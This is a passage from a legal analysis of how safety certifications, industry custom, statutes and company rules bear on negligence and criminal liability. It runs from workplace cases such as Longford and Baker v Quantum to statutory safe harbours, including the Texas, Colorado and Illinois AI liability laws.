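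The Commission could not convict anyone, so the state prosecuted Esso separately, in *DPP v Esso Australia*, under Victoria's Occupational Health and Safety Act 1985. The Act required employers to protect employees and other people so far as was practicable. The prosecutor had a harder task than a British one would, because Australia's High Court had ruled in 1990 that, under this Act, the prosecution must prove that the missing precautions were practicable.

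Esso pleaded not guilty, but in June 2001 a jury convicted it on all 11 counts. According to WSWS's *Esso Australia convicted of safety breaches in fatal gas explosion* (2001), these included failures to identify hazards, assess risks, monitor dangerous conditions and provide emergency shutdown devices. A safety management system is meant to prevent most of these failures.

Justice Philip Cummins fined Esso A$2 million. The maximum was A$2.75 million, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Australian court convicts Esso for Longford gas plant explosion* (2001). The Irish Examiner's *ESSO fined £70K after blast kills two* reports that he criticised the company's "lamentable failure to accept responsibility". He later ordered Esso to compensate 20 employees and relatives for post-traumatic stress, with payments of between A$20,000 and A$150,000, according to Energy News Bulletin.

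A certifier today might be more independent than assessors from the defendant's parent company, but its auditors would also rely on sampling and might not notice that engineers had never studied what would happen if the oil stopped flowing.

### British prosecutions and the size of the fine

Some British firms have probably been convicted of offences committed while they held an OHSAS 18001 or ISO 45001 certificate, but such cases are hard to document because reports of prosecutions need not mention the defendant's certificates. The closest well-documented case is from Northern Ireland, where a separate order imposes much the same duty as the 1974 Act, and the certificate in that case was for quality management.

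*The King v Glas-Seal (NI) Ltd* (Crown Court of Northern Ireland, 2024) describes the death of Terence Kilmartin, who had worked for a glass company since 1980. In May 2022 he was using an overhead crane to unload packs of glass weighing about 2.2 tonnes each. Investigators thought a wire sling had probably snagged on a pack he had just put down. When he moved the crane, the pack fell on him. He was standing in front of it, although the crane's wireless control would have let him stand clear.

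Glas-Seal had held a certificate under ISO 9001, the quality management standard, since 2005. It was also following its trade association's guidance and had never had a serious accident while unloading these packs. But its written procedure was one page long and did not include a check that the slings were clear before the crane was moved. Kilmartin's only formal crane training was a one-day course in 2002. The company pleaded guilty to failing to ensure his safety so far as was reasonably practicable. The judge found "unintended complacency", because the company had taken its most experienced worker's skill for granted and years without an accident had impaired its judgement.

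The judge accepted several points in the company's favour, including its good safety record, its full co-operation and its having some safety measures and training in place. He mentioned the ISO 9001 certificate when describing the company's background but did not list it as a mitigating factor.

In England and Wales, judges follow a sentencing guideline that took effect in February 2016. The court first decides how culpable the company was and how serious and likely the harm was. It then uses the company's turnover to find a starting point for the fine. Culpability is low if the company made significant efforts to deal with the risk but they proved inadequate on that occasion. It is medium if the company had systems but did not follow or apply them well enough. It is high if, for example, the company ignored recognised industry standards or failed in a serious and systemic way.

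For a company with a turnover of at least £50 million, the starting fine under the 2016 guideline in the most serious category of harm is £1.3 million for medium culpability and £300,000 for low culpability. The court can then lower the fine if the company has a good safety record or effective safety procedures, and it reduces the fine further for a guilty plea.

A certificate can support a company's claim that it made significant efforts. It will be less persuasive if the accident happened because staff routinely ignored the procedures the auditor had approved. The certificate then mainly shows that the company had a system, which fits the guideline's description of medium culpability.

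In 2017 the Court of Appeal cut the appliance maker Whirlpool's fine from £700,000 to £300,000, partly because of its "impeccable safety record", according to Cardinus, a company that sells safety training. The other reasons included Whirlpool's efforts to put things right, its early guilty plea and its profitability. In its enforcement guide *The Sentencing Hearing and Imposing the sentence*, HSE advises against referring the court to sentences in other cases, so lawyers cannot treat the result as a benchmark for other fines.

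### Whether certified workplaces have fewer injuries

ISO 45001 does not require a particular level of safety performance, but a certificate would deserve more weight if certified workplaces were safer than others.

The most relevant study, *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), examined OHSAS 18001 in the United States. According to an earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance*, the researchers combined confidential records from some of the world's largest certifiers with workplace injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to compare certified workplaces with others of similar size in the same industries.

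Certified workplaces could have fewer injuries because certification made them safer, or because safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, which researchers call a selection effect. Bureau Veritas, a certifier, reports that the study found a selection effect. BSI, another certifier, says the study also provides evidence of real improvement. Both companies have a commercial interest in evidence of real improvement. The selection effect matters more to a company that expects certification to reduce its injuries than to a customer who only wants to find a safe supplier, because the certificate is informative to the customer either way.

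An earlier study supports the same conclusion. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges. They compared each firm's performance after certification with what would have been expected without it. Safety, sales growth, productivity and profits all improved. The gains were larger in firms whose operations were complex, or so closely interdependent that a fault in one part could quickly affect the others. However, firms choose when to seek a certificate and may make other improvements at the same time, so a study of this kind cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

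This research gives a regulator some reason to expect fewer injuries at a certified site, and the regulator could reasonably consider that when deciding where to send inspectors. The research is much weaker evidence about a single precaution. Even if certification reduced injuries by a fifth on average, that would not show whether the distribution company should have bought barriers for its yard, and some certified sites would still be more dangerous than the average uncertified one.

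Injury rates are also a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster, because most of the injuries they count come from everyday accidents such as falls and strains. In 1997, the year before the Longford explosion, Esso Australia recorded no injuries that caused an employee to miss work.

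## How courts treat standards and company rules in negligence

If the injured lorry driver sued the distribution company in negligence, the driver would have to prove that a reasonable company would have done more. Both sides would look for something to measure the company's conduct against, such as the industry's usual practice, official rules or the company's own procedures.

### What the claimant has to prove

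A court usually takes the elements of negligence in this order:

1. Duty. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care. Employers owe one to their workers, and businesses owe one to visitors on their premises, so this is rarely in dispute after a workplace accident.
2. Breach. The defendant must have fallen short of the standard of care, which is what a reasonable person in its position would have done.
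3. Causation. The breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must be of a foreseeable kind. A driver who would have climbed over the barriers anyway cannot blame their absence.
4. Damage. The claimant must have suffered actual harm, not just exposure to a risk.

The court then considers any defences, such as the claimant's own carelessness, which usually reduces the compensation.

A claim can fail at any stage. The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), the knitting workers' case mentioned earlier, began with seven claims for hearing loss. Six failed because the workers could not show that noise in the jobs they were suing over had damaged their hearing. Mrs Baker could show that it had damaged hers, but the trial judge found that her employer had not been in breach.

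Standards, certificates and company rules matter mainly at the second stage, when the court decides whether there was a breach. In the United States a jury usually decides this. In England a judge decides alone and gives reasons, so English judgments contain more detail about how much a particular standard counted.

### The Carroll Towing formula

The best-known formula for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In January 1944, two men working from a tug badly adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York harbour. Six barges drifted away, and one, the Anna C, hit a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but it sank with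 its cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless, which would reduce the damages it could recover.

Judge Learned Hand went through a century of decisions about unattended boats and found no general rule. He wrote that the owner's duty depends on three things: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner that leaves out a precaution is liable if

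B < P × L.

In the earlier factory example, the burden of the guard is £60,000. The guard would reduce the risk without removing it, so the right-hand side of the formula is the expected harm it would prevent, £48,000. Because the burden is greater, the formula does not require the guard. The British statute would require it if we apply the conventional disproportion factor of 3.

But the guard fails by a small margin. It would break even if it also prevented £12,000 worth of injuries over its 20 years, or if the value of preventing a death were £3 million instead of £2.4 million. American federal agencies commonly use values above $10 million, which would make the guard clearly worthwhile.

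Courts seldom calculate so literally, and Hand did not either. He offered the algebra to bring the idea "into relief" and put no figures into it. He then described a crowded wartime harbour, short January days and barges constantly on the move. He concluded only that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had a good excuse for being away. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

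One reason to avoid arithmetic is that the parties rarely have reliable figures for the probability of harm, and people disagree about how to price a death or a lost limb. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of American law, which courts often follow but need not, keeps Hand's three factors without the multiplication. Section 3 treats the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the primary considerations in deciding whether someone took reasonable care.

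Even good statistics may not show the point at which an employer has to act. In Baker the court had tables of the extra risk of hearing loss for 60-year-olds after 40 years of noise. The increase was 6% at 86 decibels, 5% at 85 and 4% at 84, which doesn't identify such a point. Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment, approved of the trial judge's decision to rely on all the evidence, including what experts and inspectors were advising at the time.

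### Industry custom

Hand had dealt with custom 15 years earlier, in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost the last barge in its tow. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but the two tugs lacked proper radio receivers. Four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of that morning's forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The master of one of the two tugs admitted he would have sought shelter if he had received such a forecast.

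Tug owners had not generally adopted receivers. Hand accepted that prudent practice is usually common practice, but he thought an entire trade might have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote, "Courts must in the end say what is required." The tugs' owner had to share the loss with the owner of the barges, which had leaked badly and had faulty pumps.

Strictly, the case was about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but courts have applied Hand's reasoning to negligence ever since. It was also easier to decide than its reputation suggests, because some tugs carried receivers and there was no settled practice of going without them.

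Under section 13 of the Restatement, following the custom of others in similar circumstances is evidence that a defendant was not negligent, and departing from that custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence. In either case, a jury may still reach the opposite conclusion.

American courts treat written standards in much the same way. In *Lees v. Carthage College* (2013), the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, quoted an earlier ruling that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive as to negligence liability". A company could therefore offer its ISO 45001 certificate to an American jury as evidence of care, but the jury could still decide that the company should have bought the barriers. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards may also carry weight in American negligence cases.

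In a 1996 case about boatbuilding, the First Circuit held that a court needs good reason to find that an entire trade has fallen behind. The court in the tug owners' case had good reason, because receivers were available, reliable and cheap, and the danger was serious.

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye specialists negligent as a matter of law although they had followed their profession's standard practice. Glaucoma is rare in people under 40, so specialists did not routinely test them for it. The patient in this case, who was under 40, lost much of her sight to the disease, which one of her doctors thought she had probably had for at least ten years. The decision is unusual because courts normally allow the medical profession more say over its own standard of care than they allow other trades.

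### Compliance with a statute

A defendant that has obeyed every relevant statute is in a stronger position than one that has only followed custom, but it can still be negligent. Under section 16 of the Restatement, compliance with a statute is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may find that the defendant should have done more. For example, a motorist who keeps to the speed limit on an icy road may still be driving too fast.

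Compliance is persuasive when lawmakers weighed the precaution that the claimant says was missing and the accident happened in ordinary conditions, because a jury then has little reason to second-guess them. It proves much less if the rule is old or lawmakers wrote it for a different danger. Section 16 also protects a defendant that could not have taken the precaution without breaking a statute.

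Breaking a safety statute has a more definite effect than obeying one. Under section 14, a defendant that violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. The jury does not then ask whether the conduct was reasonable. A statute therefore sets a minimum standard of care for most defendants, unless the legislature has made compliance a defence.

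### A company's own rules

The leading American case on internal rules is *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright*, which the Indiana Supreme Court decided in 2002. Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the garden section of a Wal-Mart. Both sides agreed to let the jury see the store's manual, which included procedures for spills. The trial judge told the jurors that breaches of these rules tended to show what Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary care. The jury found for Wright and awarded her $420,000 after deducting her share of the fault.

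The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury instruction was wrong. The standard of care is what a reasonable store would do, regardless of what Wal-Mart believed it should do. A company may write rules that are stricter than the law requires, or write them for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping the store attractive to customers. The court thought it good policy to let companies follow best practice without that practice becoming the legal minimum.

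A company whose rules are too lax cannot lower the standard of care by believing it has done enough, for the same reason that Wal-Mart cannot raise it by believing it should do more than the law requires. The distribution company therefore could not defend itself just by pointing to the yard's score.

Although internal rules do not set the standard, a jury may learn something from them, and American states disagree about whether it should see them:

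- Most courts admit a company's rules as one piece of evidence about what was reasonable, and tell the jury that breaking them is not negligence in itself.
- New York's courts do not treat the breach of a rule as evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. Its highest court applied this approach in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005).
- Virginia's courts have generally kept private rules away from the jury when the question is what standard of care applied.

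In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), the Minnesota Supreme Court argued for excluding company rules from evidence. It reasoned that a company might, out of caution, require more of its staff than the law does, and that if claimants could use those rules against it, the company would be better off having none.

This account of the incentives is plausible, but the judges who rely on it have mostly reasoned from common sense, without evidence of how firms behave. Companies also have strong reasons to write rules down. Regulators and insurers expect them, staff need them, and a company with no procedure for an obvious danger gives the claimant an easy argument. The pressure is more likely to affect how rules are worded than whether they exist. A lawyer who expects a jury to read the manual may change "must inspect every hour" to "should inspect regularly", which is harder to break but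 less useful to the inspector.

Excluding a company's written rules can deprive an injured person of proof that the company knew about a danger and thought a precaution was feasible, which are often the hardest things to establish. An instruction like the one the Indiana court wanted lets the jury use the rules as that proof without treating them as the law.

### Stokes and the well-informed employer

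English judges usually start from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold*, a 1968 decision about a factory worker who died of cancer after years of wearing clothes soaked in mineral oil. The company's medical officer knew of the risk but had not arranged warnings or regular examinations. The court held the company liable.

Mr Justice Swanwick's summary of the law, which the Supreme Court quoted in Baker, describes a reasonable and prudent employer "taking positive thought for the safety of his workers". Such an employer may follow a recognised and general practice that others have used for a substantial period without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be "clearly bad". Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date. An employer that knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than the usual precautions. The employer must also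 weigh the likelihood and seriousness of injury against the effectiveness, cost and inconvenience of precautions, which are roughly the factors that Hand put into a formula.

A 1984 case about deafness in shipyards, *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers*, added a category that Swanwick had not covered. The practice of ignoring shipyard noise had not continued without mishap, because the noise had plainly injured people, yet for decades the whole industry had regarded deafness as unavoidable. Mr Justice Mustill held that an employer is not liable for a risk that people at the time see as an inescapable part of the work. He added that a court should be slow to blame an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow". The position changes when attitudes, knowledge or technology change. He dated that change to 1963, when the government published the booklet *Noise and the Worker* and effective ear protection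 was available.

### Baker v Quantum Clothing

In Baker, the courts applied these principles to a numerical limit. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15. For 18 years she worked in noise averaging about 85 decibels over an eight-hour day, and never much more than 86. She lost a little of her hearing, and the noise contributed slightly to ringing in her ears. The trial judge valued her injury at £5,000, but hers was a test case for many others.

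The decibel scale is logarithmic. Each increase of three decibels doubles the energy of the sound, so noise at 90 decibels has about three times the energy of noise at 85.

In 1972 the Department of Employment published a code of practice, drafted by an expert committee, that set a limit of 90 decibels for eight hours of steady noise. The code described this as a maximum acceptable level rather than a desirable one, and warned that the limits were "not in themselves guaranteed to remove all risk" of hearing loss, because some people are more susceptible than others. British and international standards published in 1975 and 1976 made it possible to estimate how many workers would suffer hearing loss below the limit.

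Industry and its regulators nevertheless worked to 90 decibels. Factory inspectors concentrated on the many workplaces above that level, and consultants taught that figure on training courses. HSE used the same figure in the regulations it proposed in 1981. The European Commission proposed 85 in 1982 but withdrew its draft two years later. A weaker European directive followed in 1986, requiring employers to make ear protectors available above 85 decibels and workers to wear them above 90. The British government consulted on the directive from 1987, and regulations took effect on 1 January 1990.

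The trial judge held that a reasonable employer with average knowledge could rely on the code until the terms of the directive became generally known during that consultation. He then allowed employers two years to organise protection. According to the UK Supreme Court's official summary, the average employer therefore had no liability in negligence before 1 January 1990, nearly 18 years after the code appeared. The Court of Appeal preferred earlier dates, but in 2011 the Supreme Court restored the judge's dates by three votes to two.

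| Employer | Trial judge and Supreme Court majority | Court of Appeal | Dissenting judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum (Mrs Baker's employer) | 1 January 1990 | Late 1983 | Late 1970s |
| Guy Warwick | 1 January 1990 | January 1988 | Late 1970s |
| Courtaulds and Pretty Polly | Start of 1985 | Late 1983 | Late 1970s |

The dates mark when each employer could first be liable in negligence for failing to protect workers from noise between 85 and 90 decibels. Mrs Baker's claim failed because her exposure at that level ended before 1990.

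Guy Warwick, a small firm with fewer than 400 employees, benefited from the code even though there was no evidence that anyone there had heard of it. The court asked what a reasonable employer would have done, and a reasonable employer would have accepted 90 decibels.

### Why Courtaulds and Pretty Polly were liable earlier

Courtaulds, a large textile group, set up a noise committee that first met in March 1983. The company's legal department and medical officer strongly recommended hearing protectors for everyone exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. Courtaulds had also opposed the European proposal because of its cost, but had not argued that such noise was harmless. At Pretty Polly, a table in an internal memorandum of December 1982 put the risk of hearing damage after 40 years at 10% for 85 decibels and 21% for 90. According to the memorandum, removing the risk entirely would require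 keeping noise below about 80 decibels.

The trial judge found that by the beginning of 1983 both companies understood the risk well enough that they had to act. He allowed them two years to put protection in place, so they were in breach from the start of 1985. He admitted that it was "not attractive" for companies with safety departments and medical officers to be worse off than those that "wallow in relative ignorance", but he thought this was unavoidable when the test depends on what each employer understood.

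The Supreme Court judges disagreed on this point. Lord Mance accepted that an employer should be liable if its extra resources or diligence produce new knowledge. But he thought Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had discovered nothing new. In his view, they had looked at the same published material as everyone else and decided earlier that the risk deserved attention, and it was wrong to penalise them for that. Lord Dyson replied that a company has to act once it appreciates that an official limit is no longer acceptable. Lord Mance's view did not win a majority, so the trial judge's earlier date stood.

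An employer that learns new facts about a danger therefore clearly loses the protection of an accepted limit. It probably also loses that protection if it only reaches a more cautious opinion about known facts, but the authority for that is weaker.

The result gives a cynical company a reason not to investigate. But not investigating is a poor strategy, because Swanwick's test covers what an employer ought to know as well as what it knows. Courtaulds and Pretty Polly could also have avoided liability by acting on their own conclusions. The trial judge found that neither cost nor difficulty was a valid reason for a reasonable employer not to offer hearing protection at noise levels below 90 decibels.

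### The dissent and the limits of the decision

Lord Kerr, dissenting, thought that the code could not excuse employers who had ignored its warning. The minister's foreword had called it "a blueprint for action", and Lord Kerr said it was not "a blueprint for inaction". He reasoned that anyone relying on the code must have known that noise below 90 decibels would damage some workers' hearing, that from 1976 employers could have worked out roughly how many would be harmed, and that ear protectors were cheap. He would have held the employers negligent from the late 1970s. Lord Clarke, the other dissenter, had at first been attracted by the employers' case, but Lord Kerr's reasoning persuaded him.

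Lord Kerr was especially critical of the expert evidence. An engineer called by Courtaulds agreed that he had advised on how to comply with the law and the code, rather than on how to avoid foreseeable risk to the workforce. Lord Kerr thought the obvious question was how to avoid that risk, and that an employer should not escape liability just because neither it nor its adviser had asked.

The majority replied that this relied too much on hindsight. Hardly anyone in industry had used the statistical tables at the time, and one could equally have used them to condemn noise at 84 or 83 decibels. That is a fair point about where to set the limit, but it does not fully answer Lord Kerr, since employers could have offered cheap ear protectors to the workers at risk without settling on an exact safe level.

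The majority did not give every code the same protection. Lord Dyson said that no rule of law makes an official code the standard of care, although following one will often be a defence. He gave three examples of when it would not be:

- heavy lobbying by interested parties had lowered the standard;
- the code covered a field in which workers, unions, employers and legislators had all become apathetic or fatalistic;
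- the code had failed to keep up with technology and scientific understanding.

In his view, the noise code had none of these defects. It was clear, official and written by experts, and it gave a specific figure for the danger that injured Mrs Baker. The distribution company has no comparable code, only a limit it chose for itself.

Mrs Baker had also relied on the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal had held that an officially acceptable level of risk was irrelevant to that duty, and had awarded her two-thirds of the £5,000 for exposure from January 1978. The majority disagreed, holding that both what is "safe" and what is reasonably practicable depend on the knowledge and standards of the time. An accepted limit could therefore protect an employer under that Act as well as in negligence.

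Lord Mance's criticism of the gross disproportion test has less authority than this part of the decision. He had already decided the case on the meaning of "safe", so he did not need to settle what "reasonably practicable" meant. Lord Dyson expressly adopted two paragraphs of his discussion of reasonable practicability, but not the one containing that criticism. Lord Kerr, in dissent, held that an employer does have to show gross disproportion.

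Cetnik and Keen (2011), in *Back to the future?*, suggested that the case could affect claims for occupational illness in general, not just those about noise. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* reported that employers and insurers had welcomed the decision as a victory for common sense, but the article itself called it unsatisfactory in some crucial areas, and not only for claimants. A defendant relying on an accepted limit still has to show that the limit was a reasonable guide at the time, and a claimant can use the defendant's own memoranda to dispute this.

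## When a statute makes conformity a defence

In Baker, the noise code protected employers because the judges decided that a reasonable employer would have relied on it. A legislature can take that decision away from judges by stating in a statute what legal effect conformity with a code, standard or plan has. A safe harbour is a provision that protects anyone who meets stated conditions from some or all liability. If the protection is complete, the conditions are a legal ceiling, meaning the most that the law requires.

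### What to look for in the text

The protection may appear several pages away from the duty it limits, but its wording is usually recognisable. The table lists the kinds of protection from strongest to weakest.

| Provision | Typical wording | What the other side can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | "shall not be held liable" | Nothing, unless an exception applies |
| Preemption | No state may add a requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones | Claim that the defendant broke the federal requirement itself |
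| Deemed compliance | "is to be treated as complying" | Show that the defendant did not follow the code, or rely on a different law |
| Affirmative defence | "is entitled to an affirmative defense" | Hold the defendant to proving that it conformed |
| Rebuttable presumption | "there is a rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care | Bring evidence that the defendant was careless anyway |
| Mere evidence | Compliance "does not exempt a person from liability" | Argue the whole case, with conformity as one fact among others |

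The order is only a rough guide, because a weak protection against every claim can be worth more than a strong one against a rare kind. A provision's value also depends on whether it protects against action by the regulator, the injured person or both, and on what conduct forfeits it. Who wrote the conditions for protection matters most, because a company that wrote its own has largely decided how much care it can be legally required to take.

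### Preemption in medical devices and cars

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, sometimes including negligence claims. A 1976 US statute forbids states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court has applied the statute in two cases against the manufacturer Medtronic, with opposite results.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let Medtronic sell the device because it was "substantially equivalent" to others already on the market. Such reviews took the agency about 20 hours on average and compared the new device with an old one whose safety the agency might never have assessed. The Court let Lohr's claims go ahead.

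In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that federal law barred Charles Riegel's negligence claim over a Medtronic catheter. The catheter had burst in his artery when his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. It had gone through premarket approval, in which the FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours per application and weighed probable benefits against probable risks. Medtronic then needed permission for any change to the design or labelling that affected safety. The Court reasoned that a jury that demanded a safer catheter would be adding a requirement to the federal ones. Justice Scalia thought a jury would see only the harm a design had done, because the patients it had helped were not in court.

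Medtronic designed both devices, but only the design in Riegel's case was one that a public agency had judged safe enough and then required Medtronic to keep to. An ISO 45001 certificate is closer to the clearance in Lohr's case, because the auditor does not judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Congress gave car makers much less protection. Under its motor vehicle safety statute, complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law. This is a savings clause, which leaves other legal duties and remedies in force. It makes compliance only evidence of care, even though a government department wrote the standards.

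A savings clause does not preserve every claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver who had hit a tree argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The federal standard had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other automatic restraints during a gradual introduction. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal law displaced her claim because it would obstruct that policy. Anyone relying on a savings clause, such as the one in California's frontier AI law, should therefore ask whether the regulator meant to leave the company a choice. Congress could also override a state law like California's directly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would do so.

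### Deemed compliance under the Online Safety Act

From 2018, Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, developed a proposal for a statutory duty of care on social media companies. They took the 1974 Act as a model. Parliament would state the outcome it wanted, the companies would work out how to reduce the harm their services caused, and a regulator would enforce the duty. The British government adopted the idea in a 2019 white paper, but the Online Safety Act 2023 replaced the single duty with a long list of narrower ones.

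The Act also gave codes of practice a stronger effect than they have in workplace safety. Ofcom, the communications regulator, issues codes that recommend measures for particular duties. Under section 49, a provider that takes the measures recommended for a duty "is to be treated as complying" with it. Taking those measures can therefore satisfy the whole duty, including any part the code doesn't cover.

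Suppose a video platform's own risk assessment finds that a new feature helps adults contact children, but the relevant code recommends no measures for such features. The platform still had to carry out the assessment, because following the codes does not discharge that duty. But once it has adopted every measure the code recommends, the law treats it as having done enough to reduce the risk. An employer in the same position would have to consider what else was reasonably practicable.

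The Online Safety Act Network, a group that Woods advises, has criticised this gap. Ofcom can narrow it by adding measures to its codes, as it proposed to do in 2025, but each addition needs evidence, consultation and a minister's involvement. Platforms can lobby throughout, but they do not write the codes, and a platform that uses its own methods instead loses the automatic protection and has to satisfy the underlying duty.

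### Ohio's defence for data breaches

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives businesses an affirmative defence, which the defendant must raise and prove. The defence applies to tort claims, such as negligence, that allege that a failure to take reasonable security measures led to a breach of personal data. It does not cover claims for breach of contract.

To qualify, a business must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a framework on the statute's list. The list includes several publications from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family of security standards. When the publisher revises a framework, the business has a year to conform to the new version. The programme must also suit the size of the business, the sensitivity of the data, and the cost and availability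 of security tools.

If thieves stole customer records from an Ohio company, a certificate under one of these standards would help the company prove conformity but would not be conclusive. The customers could still show that the company's programme required it to encrypt the stolen database and that it had not done so.

Outside bodies, not Ohio businesses, set the conditions in the frameworks. But businesses choose from the listed frameworks, and the main ISO security standard lets each organisation set its own criteria for accepting risk. A court has some room to reject criteria that are too lax, because the programme must suit the business. The Ohio legislature described the Act as an incentive and said it did not create a minimum standard, so a business without a programme faces the same negligence law as before.

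### The Texas and Colorado AI laws

Texas adapted this approach to AI in *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026. The Act prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company 60 days' notice, and cannot sue if the company fixes the problem and documents the fix in that time.

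Three further provisions protect defendants:

- Section 552.105(c) creates a rebuttable presumption that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". The company does not have to conform to anything to benefit. The presumption may seldom matter, since the main prohibitions require intent.
- Section 552.105(e) protects a defendant that discovers its own violation in certain ways. One is an internal review process, provided that the defendant substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.
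- Section 552.056(e) treats a federally insured bank as complying with the ban on discrimination if it obeys all federal and state banking laws.

*Texas 89th Legislature*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Walker, presents compliance with the NIST profile as a defence in its own right. The statute's wording supports a narrower reading, in which compliance counts only if the company also found the violation through its own review. Relying on the broader reading would therefore be risky for a developer. The Act does not name ISO/IEC 42001, but a developer could plausibly argue that it is a recognised framework.

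The AI framework underlying NIST's profile does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may tolerate. A Texas company can therefore meet NIST's criteria for managing risk while setting its own limit on the risk it accepts.

The Texas Act gives injured people no right to sue under it. It also provides that the chapter is "not subject to" a private right of action for a violation of "any other law". A defendant might cite that phrase against a negligence claim, but that would be an unusual way for a statute to abolish such claims.

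Colorado has moved away from defences of this kind. Its 2024 AI law would have required reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says that companies using AI for important decisions about people could have shown that care with a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework. LawFuel, a legal news site, adds that they could instead have based the programme on ISO/IEC 42001.

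Colorado repealed the law before its start date of 30 June 2026, and the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. A company that built a NIST or ISO programme to qualify for protection in Colorado can now use that programme only as evidence of care under other laws.

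The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the replacement, still lets lenders use a notice required by federal credit law to satisfy its notice rules, but only if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements. The Texas provision on banks has no such condition, so a bank could comply with it even if no banking law addressed the discrimination in question.

### Illinois SB 3444, clause by clause

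In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* in the Illinois General Assembly, which would have given frontier AI developers immunity if they met conditions they largely wrote themselves.

Section 5 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model itself doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

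The immunity therefore covered only the worst outcomes. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon that seriously injured 99 people, the developer could still have been liable in negligence, but the immunity would have applied if the weapon had seriously injured 100.

Section 10(a) provided that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and adhered to it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at the time of release. Carelessness short of recklessness would not have removed this immunity. A breach of the protocol after release, such as a failure to monitor for misuse, would not have removed it either, unless the breach amounted to recklessness.

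The developer did not have to publish these documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from a model it had already evaluated. A court could have tested whether that belief was reasonable.

Section 15 required the protocol to include the "thresholds used by the developer" to identify a critical risk. For each threshold, the developer had to give "an illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take". A developer could hardly breach a protocol that listed only actions it might take. The bill set no minimum for the thresholds and required no particular safeguard.

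In the earlier example, a developer found its model below its own "High" level and released it without a cheap filter. Suppose someone then used the model to make a biological weapon that killed 100 people. If the developer had published the required documents and kept to its protocol, the victims' families could not have won by proving that the filter was cheap and would have worked. They would have had to prove recklessness, which usually means the defendant knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. The developer could have cited its own test result as evidence that it knew of no such risk. The threshold it had chosen would have helped it both meet the conditions for immunity and avoid the exception.

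Section 10(b) offered two shortcuts to a developer that had already produced a similar protocol. The developer could agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with codes of practice, or sign an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The bill did not require the models to do well in that evaluation or the developer to act on the results.

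A developer that took either shortcut would be "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)". Read literally, that wording might have protected even a reckless developer, because the exception for recklessness is in the same subsection. The official synopsis suggests that the shortcuts replaced only the publication requirements, and a court would probably have agreed.

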